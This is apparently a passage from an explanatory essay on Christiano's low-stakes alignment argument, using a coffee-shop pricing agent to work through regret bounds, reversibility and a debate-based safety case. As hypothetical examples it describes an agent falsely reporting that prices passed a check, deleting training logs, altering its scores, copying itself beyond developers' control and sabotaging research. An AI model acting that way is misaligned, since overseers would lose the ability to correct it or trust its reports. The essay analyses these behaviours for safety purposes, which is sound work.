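The sum is exact whatever kind of model makes the decisions, because it follows from the definition of $U_t$. The limit on the sum comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that adjust after each decision based on its result. A standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, provably achieves regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss it minimises is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point) and the model it is compared with stays fixed. Christiano works through the case $k=1$ and expects longer latencies to work similarly.

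This step is heuristic for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Christiano argues that if training can't find the best possible network, aligned and unaligned models are both limited by this, and the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. These are reasonable grounds for expecting something like the bound to hold, but being close to the best learnable model doesn't help the coffee shop much if that model is still bad at pricing.

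Some guarantees exist without convexity, but they are weak. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, if efficiency is ignored, a randomised algorithm can achieve regret of about $\sqrt{dT\ln T}$ on bounded losses that don't change too abruptly, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $T$ is the number of decisions. For a model with a billion parameters, and ignoring constants, this bound on average regret would fall below the maximum possible loss only after about 24 billion decisions.

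Two other gaps remain. The aligned model used for comparison changes as the actual model improves, but the standard theorem assumes a fixed one. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle this. Developers also can't calculate $U_t$, because the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. He therefore settles for the actual model doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people can judge at the time.

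### How much does the bound allow?

Suppose each decision by the shop's agent can cost at most £50, and the agent makes 1,000 decisions before its developers can use them to retrain it. Then $\rho$ is £50, $k$ is 1,000, and the maximum total loss before retraining is $\rho k$, or £50,000.

Over a million decisions, and ignoring constants, Christiano's bound is $50 \times 1{,}000 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, which is £50 million, or £50 a decision. This isn't useful, because the agent already couldn't lose more than £50 a decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound is £500 million, or £5 a decision. The bound is useful only when $T$ is greater than $k^2$.

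Researchers have proved tighter bounds for online learning with delayed feedback. In 2002, Weinberger and Ordentlich analysed a method that runs $k$ separate copies of a learning algorithm and gives them decisions in turn. By the time a copy has to decide again, the feedback on its last decision has arrived, so no copy experiences a delay. Each copy handles $T/k$ decisions and has regret of about $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, which makes the total

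$$k \times \rho\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

Orabona describes this rate as optimal, even though the copies don't share what they learn. He also derives the same rate for an ordinary learning algorithm that receives its feedback late.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári extended the method to varying delays in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013). They also found that delay does much less damage if each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution, since it then adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it.

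| Bound, ignoring constants | 1 million decisions | 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision as bad as possible, $\rho T$ | £50m (£50 each) | £5bn (£50 each) |
| Christiano's, $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ | £50m (£50 each) | £500m (£5 each) |
| Delayed feedback, any sequence of situations, $\rho\sqrt{kT}$ | £1.6m (£1.58 each) | £15.8m (16p each) |
| Delayed feedback, unchanging distribution, $\rho\sqrt{T} + \rho k$ | £100,000 (10p each) | £550,000 (0.6p each) |

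The last row is a poor fit for AI agents because it assumes that situations don't change. Christiano's argument is meant to cover changing situations, and an agent's own decisions affect what it faces next. The third row doesn't make that assumption, and its bound is still much tighter than Christiano's. At 1,000 prices a day with monthly retraining, $k$ is about 30,000. Christiano's bound would start to be useful after 900 million decisions, or nearly 2,500 years. The third row's bound would start to be useful after a month and would be about £14 a decision after a year.

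Some problems allow even lower regret. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) proves a bound for linear regression, a simple way to predict numbers, that grows with the smaller of $k\ln T$ and $\sqrt{kT}$ when the delay is constant. With a delay of 1,000 and 100 million decisions, these are about 18,000 and 316,000. But all the delay results in this comparison assume simple or convex problems, so they have the same gap as Christiano's bound for neural networks.

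No learning algorithm can remove the initial exposure of $\rho k$, because the agent makes its first $k$ decisions without any feedback. If the shop can't survive losing £50,000, a low average after 100 million decisions is irrelevant. The shop has to reduce $k$ by retraining sooner or reduce $\rho$ by making each mistake less costly.

### Where reversibility enters

Reversibility reduces $\rho$. $U_t$ already includes recovery, because it is defined on the assumption that the system acts well at every step after the bad decision. For example, an aligned agent that found a wrong price in the database would correct it and tell someone. The loss from the original decision is therefore whatever is not recovered, including any harm done in the meantime and the resources spent on recovery. The argument works only if this loss is small for every decision the agent could make.

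Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert, had already used a similar calculation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also replace the expert's decisions with the learner's one at a time. They prove that

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon,$$

where $J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi^*)$ are the total costs of the learner and the expert over $T$ steps, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

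Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner makes the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time. If the expert can always recover at an extra cost of 2, the learner's mistakes add at most 20 to the total. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ could be close to 1,000. The formula then limits the extra cost only to almost 10,000, which guarantees nothing because the task can't cost more than 1,000.

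Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the equivalent quantity the recoverability parameter:

$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\left( Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,\pi_h^*(x)) - Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a) \right)_+$$

Here $Q_h^{\pi^*}(x,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $h$ and following the expert afterward, and $\pi_h^*(x)$ is the action the expert would take. The plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Christiano's $\rho$ has the same structure, with an aligned system in place of the expert.

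*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three small problems in which recovery takes one step, takes several steps, or is impossible. If recovery takes $m$ steps, a learner that receives corrections in the situations it reaches can keep its total error proportional to $mT\epsilon$. If recovery is impossible, the error can grow with $T^2\epsilon$ under every method considered. The error of a learner that only studies recordings of the expert can grow that fast even when recovery takes one step, because the learner may never have seen how to recover. Foster and colleagues show that studying recordings can work much better if the learner can match the expert exactly, so feedback on its own mistakes isn't always essential.

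An error rate doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a car learning to drive near a cliff. If the car learns only to minimize disagreements with an expert driver, it may learn to drive off the cliff, because the expert's choices are very easy to predict after that. They instead train the learner on how much loss would follow from each action if the expert took over afterwards, which is close to training on $U_t$.

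This has its own weakness, because the expert may be better at recovering than the learner can become. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a choice between a short road with cliffs on either side and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road, so the training favours it, but the learner eventually falls off. Similarly, deleting the coffee shop's order records might seem a minor loss if a flawless agent could rebuild them from payment records in an hour, but it's a much worse decision if the actual agent would rebuild them badly. Christiano partly avoids this problem by comparing the system with an aligned model of similar ability. Anyone estimating $\rho$ should likewise consider the recovery that the actual agent and staff could manage.

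### Testing the three senses

Suppose the shop needs $\rho$ to be no more than £50. These invented cases show how the senses can come apart from that limit:

| What the agent does | Cost of recovery | Other loss | Total | Within £50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the order database, which the hosting company restores three days later | £500 | £8,000 in lost business | £8,500 | No |
| Takes the checkout offline for an hour, until an employee enters one command | £1 | £900 in lost sales | £901 | No |
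| Misfiles 2,000 invoices, which staff sort by hand before anyone needs them | £300 | None | £300 | No |
| Sets a wrong price, which an employee corrects before anyone sees it | £2 | None | £2 | Yes |
| Misspells a customer's name in a thank-you note | No recovery | 10p of goodwill | 10p | Yes |

*Reversible in principle* isn't enough. The hosting company could restore the database, but the shop still lost £8,500. This sense allows any cost or delay, so it puts no limit on $\rho$.

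*Reversible at acceptable cost* is enough only if interim harm is small and the accepted cost fits within the limit. The checkout command costs £1, which anyone would accept, but the shop loses £900 in sales before somebody enters the command. People may also accept a cost once but not repeatedly. If each refund costs the shop £40, a thousand refunds before the next retraining would cost £40,000. Losses to customers and suppliers must also count toward the limit, even if only the shop decides what is acceptable.

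*Reversed before harm* is enough for a low-stakes argument if reversal is cheap. It rules out harm before the reversal, so only the cost of reversing the action remains. The misfiled invoices harmed nobody, but sorting them still cost £300.

The shop also has to know that the reversal will happen in time. If an undo fails once in 100 attempts and each failure costs £100,000, the expected loss is at least £1,000 per attempt. For the expected loss to stay within £50, the undo could fail at most once in 2,000 attempts, even if successful attempts cost nothing.

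An action doesn't need to be reversible in any of the three senses when the loss is trivial. The shop can't unsend the thank-you note, but it could send a thousand and lose only £100 of goodwill. Requiring every action to be reversible would therefore stop the agent from doing a lot of harmless work.

A slow reversal doesn't always increase $\rho$. Suppose a wrong price costs the shop £1 for each further decision the agent makes before correcting it. An aligned agent would correct the price at its next decision, so setting it wrongly costs only £1. If the actual agent leaves it alone for 1,000 decisions, the shop loses about £1,000, but in the argument each missed opportunity to correct the price accounts for only about £1 of that. A mistake that lasts for days can therefore be low-stakes if the harm builds up slowly and the agent could correct it at any time. But in the PocketOS case, customers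 arrived for their cars before anyone could restore the bookings, so even perfect behaviour after the deletion would have left a large loss.

### A deleted file, a leaked record and a misled supervisor

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the file with next month's staff rota. If a backup exists and nobody needs the rota yet, an employee can restore it in five minutes, for perhaps £2. The deletion is then reversible in all three senses and well within the limit. Without a backup, somebody has to ask every employee again when they can work, which might cost £150. The shop can find out beforehand which case applies, and it can lower $\rho$ by making backups that the agent can't delete.

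A leaked customer record isn't reversible in any of the three senses, but the loss depends on what the record contains and who receives it. If the agent tells a courier that a customer bought paper filters, the loss is close to zero. If it sends her address to a violent former partner, an aligned agent could warn her and the shop could pay for her to move, but the loss would still be far above £50. Since $\rho$ depends on the worst decision available, an agent that can read addresses like hers and write to anyone isn't in a low-stakes setting, even if it has only leaked orders for paper filters. The shop can change this by restricting which records the agent can read or where it can send them.

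The hardest case for the argument is the supervisor who stops reviewing prices because the agent falsely reports that they passed an automatic check. An aligned agent would correct the report at its next decision, and she would start reviewing prices again. Measured by $U_t$, the loss from the false report may be only a few minutes of her time plus any influence that survives the correction.

But the actual agent may not correct the report. Until somebody does, the developers won't know about the wrong prices and can't retrain the agent on them. The false report leaves $\rho$ almost unchanged but increases the latency. If the agent sets 14,000 more unchecked prices, the exposure rises from £50,000 to £700,000. If she also marks wrong prices as correct, retraining teaches the agent to repeat its mistakes. The argument therefore holds only if somebody tells her the truth soon.

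### One dangerous tool

A single rarely used tool can determine $\rho$ for the whole system. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 per cent of tool calls appear irreversible is therefore no evidence that an agent's work is low-stakes. If 992 of every 1,000 calls can lose at most £1 each and the other eight can lose up to £10,000 each, then $\rho$ is £10,000 and the exposure over 1,000 decisions is £10 million.

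If something limits the agent to eight uses of the dangerous tool, the exposure falls from £10 million to $992 \times £1 + 8 \times £10{,}000$, or £80,992. If the agent merely tends to use the tool eight times, the exposure is still £10 million, because a malfunctioning agent could use it at every step. A better option may be to remove the tool or have a person approve each use, so that the argument covers only the agent's other decisions.

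Christiano recognised that many real systems won't meet the low-stakes condition. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, he imagined a system that works well except that in one of every quadrillion decisions it starts killing everyone. Its average performance in testing would look excellent, and even a test of a billion decisions would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including such a failure. He treats these high-stakes decisions as a separate problem from low-stakes ones.

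He also told Filan that he likes to study the low-stakes case on its own because its assumption is about the environment, where it's "impossible to mess things up super fast", and doesn't require the AI system to have good motives. This also makes the assumption easier to check, because a company can examine its agent's tools, permissions and spending limits without knowing the agent's motives.

### Copies that fail together

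A company may run many copies of the same model. If 200 copies each make 1,000 decisions before retraining, $k$ is 200,000 and the exposure is £10 million instead of £50,000. The copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they have the same weights. If one misreads a supplier's new price format, the others probably will too.

The bound $\rho k$ holds even when mistakes are correlated, because it already allows for every decision going wrong. But correlated mistakes can make an estimate of $\rho$ much too low if people estimate it by imagining one mistake while everything else works. Suppose the shop keeps ten copies of its order records and an agent deletes one. The loss is perhaps £1, because nine copies are left. If ten agents each delete one, the first nine deletions cost £1 each, but the last could cost the shop £1 million. So $\rho$ is £1 million unless something prevents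 the agents from getting down to one copy.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) makes the equivalent assumption for several learners, that one agent's departure from the expert's behaviour at a single step does at most a fixed amount of harm. This excludes a "car crash", a joint mistake from which even the expert couldn't recover. A company can't just assume that its agents won't cause one. It could use a shared program to limit all its agents together to deleting one copy of any record a day, and retrain or stop them all when one makes a serious mistake.

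### Small changes that add up

A series of changes can be irreversible even if each one could have been undone when the agent made it. Suppose the shop's agent moves one product a week from a local supplier to a cheaper one. The shop could move any product back the next day for £10. After 40 weeks the local supplier has lost so much business that it closes, and replacing it costs the shop £4,000.

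The low-stakes calculation has to include how much each switch contributes to the supplier's closure. If each one adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the supplier will close, its expected cost is £100 on top of any cost of switching back. The calculation remains valid, but a supervisor who asks only whether she could reverse this week's switch will put the cost at £10. She needs to account for the cumulative change, for example by limiting how much business the agent may move in a year.

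Christiano warned about this when he introduced the argument. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. The situation would deteriorate gradually, and nobody would recognise any single piece as harmful.

This doesn't contradict his argument, which assumes that developers have a good objective. They could train the system to stop if they could recognise the harm in each piece, but otherwise retraining may reinforce the harmful behaviour, however small each step is. A low-stakes setting can therefore still be dangerous, and reversibility helps only if people can tell what to reverse.

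### Damage to the retraining

Some actions do most of their harm by stopping people from correcting the system later. An agent might delete the logs that developers use for training, alter the scores given to its decisions or copy itself to a computer that the developers don't control.

The definition of $\rho$ largely misses this kind of harm. $U_t$ assumes aligned behaviour after the current decision, and an aligned system doesn't need retraining, so switching off the retraining appears to do almost no harm. In reality the system keeps making bad decisions. If it has 10 million decisions left to make and each can lose £50, the exposure is £500 million. The error is in assuming that $k$ will still be 1,000 after the agent has acted, since the sum itself would include all those later losses.

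Christiano's low-stakes condition includes the requirement that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources from people. For the coffee shop, this could mean storing the training data and logs where its agent can't change them, letting somebody else decide when to retrain, and keeping a way to turn the agent off without its cooperation. Restoring a deleted log from a backup takes little effort, but the company first has to notice that the log is missing, so reversibility is weaker protection here than denying the agent access.

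### The low-stakes condition in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages research, for example by producing false results.

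Their agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge decides who wins. This training continues while the agent is in use.

Buhl and colleagues first state the low-stakes condition as Christiano does. The product $\rho k$ must be small relative to the total value at stake. Since training through debate won't produce a perfect system, they also give a bound that allows for a remaining error rate $\varepsilon'$:

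$$O\left(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T\right)$$

The added term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average per decision never falls to zero. With $\rho$ at £50 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the term comes to 50p a decision, or £50 million over 100 million decisions. Only a lower error rate or a smaller loss per error would reduce it, and retraining more often wouldn't.

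The safety case itself uses a simpler condition based on counting. Let $Z$ be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The developers have to show that the agent can't take $Z$ bad actions in one run, given its error rate. They assume every error is as harmful as an adversary could make it, because they can't tell which errors the debates will miss.

Counting accounts for small changes that add up, but the result depends heavily on whether errors occur together. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent and $Z$ is 50. If errors are independent, the agent makes about ten per run and will practically never make 50. But if it makes no errors in 99 runs and takes only bad actions in the hundredth, its average error rate is still 1 per cent, and one run in a hundred exceeds the limit. Buhl and colleagues propose using a probability distribution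 for the error rate instead of a single number, which could account for such runs if the developers know how likely they are.

The design relies on reversal inside the data centre and on prevention for anything that leaves it. Resetting the data centre easily restores the computers and stops the agent from preparing sabotage over many runs, but it can't change what researchers believe after reading a false paper. The company therefore trains a separate "checker" version of the model to debate the paper repeatedly before anyone uses the paper, and rejects it unless it passes every time.

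Buhl and colleagues list several ways their low-stakes claim could fail. The agent might become more capable during use, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do serious harm. It might write true but misleading statements that the debates don't catch and that add up over many papers. It might interfere with the reset or the retraining. Separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they all use the same underlying model.

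Buhl and colleagues don't claim that current techniques make the argument strong, and they expect the low-stakes condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those systems, they suggest applying similar training to candidate actions, which are actions the system has proposed but not carried out. A rejected candidate has no effect outside the system, so nobody has to reverse it. But this would only reduce the number of bad actions that get through, and they acknowledge that it wouldn't fully solve the problem when a few are enough to cause a disaster.
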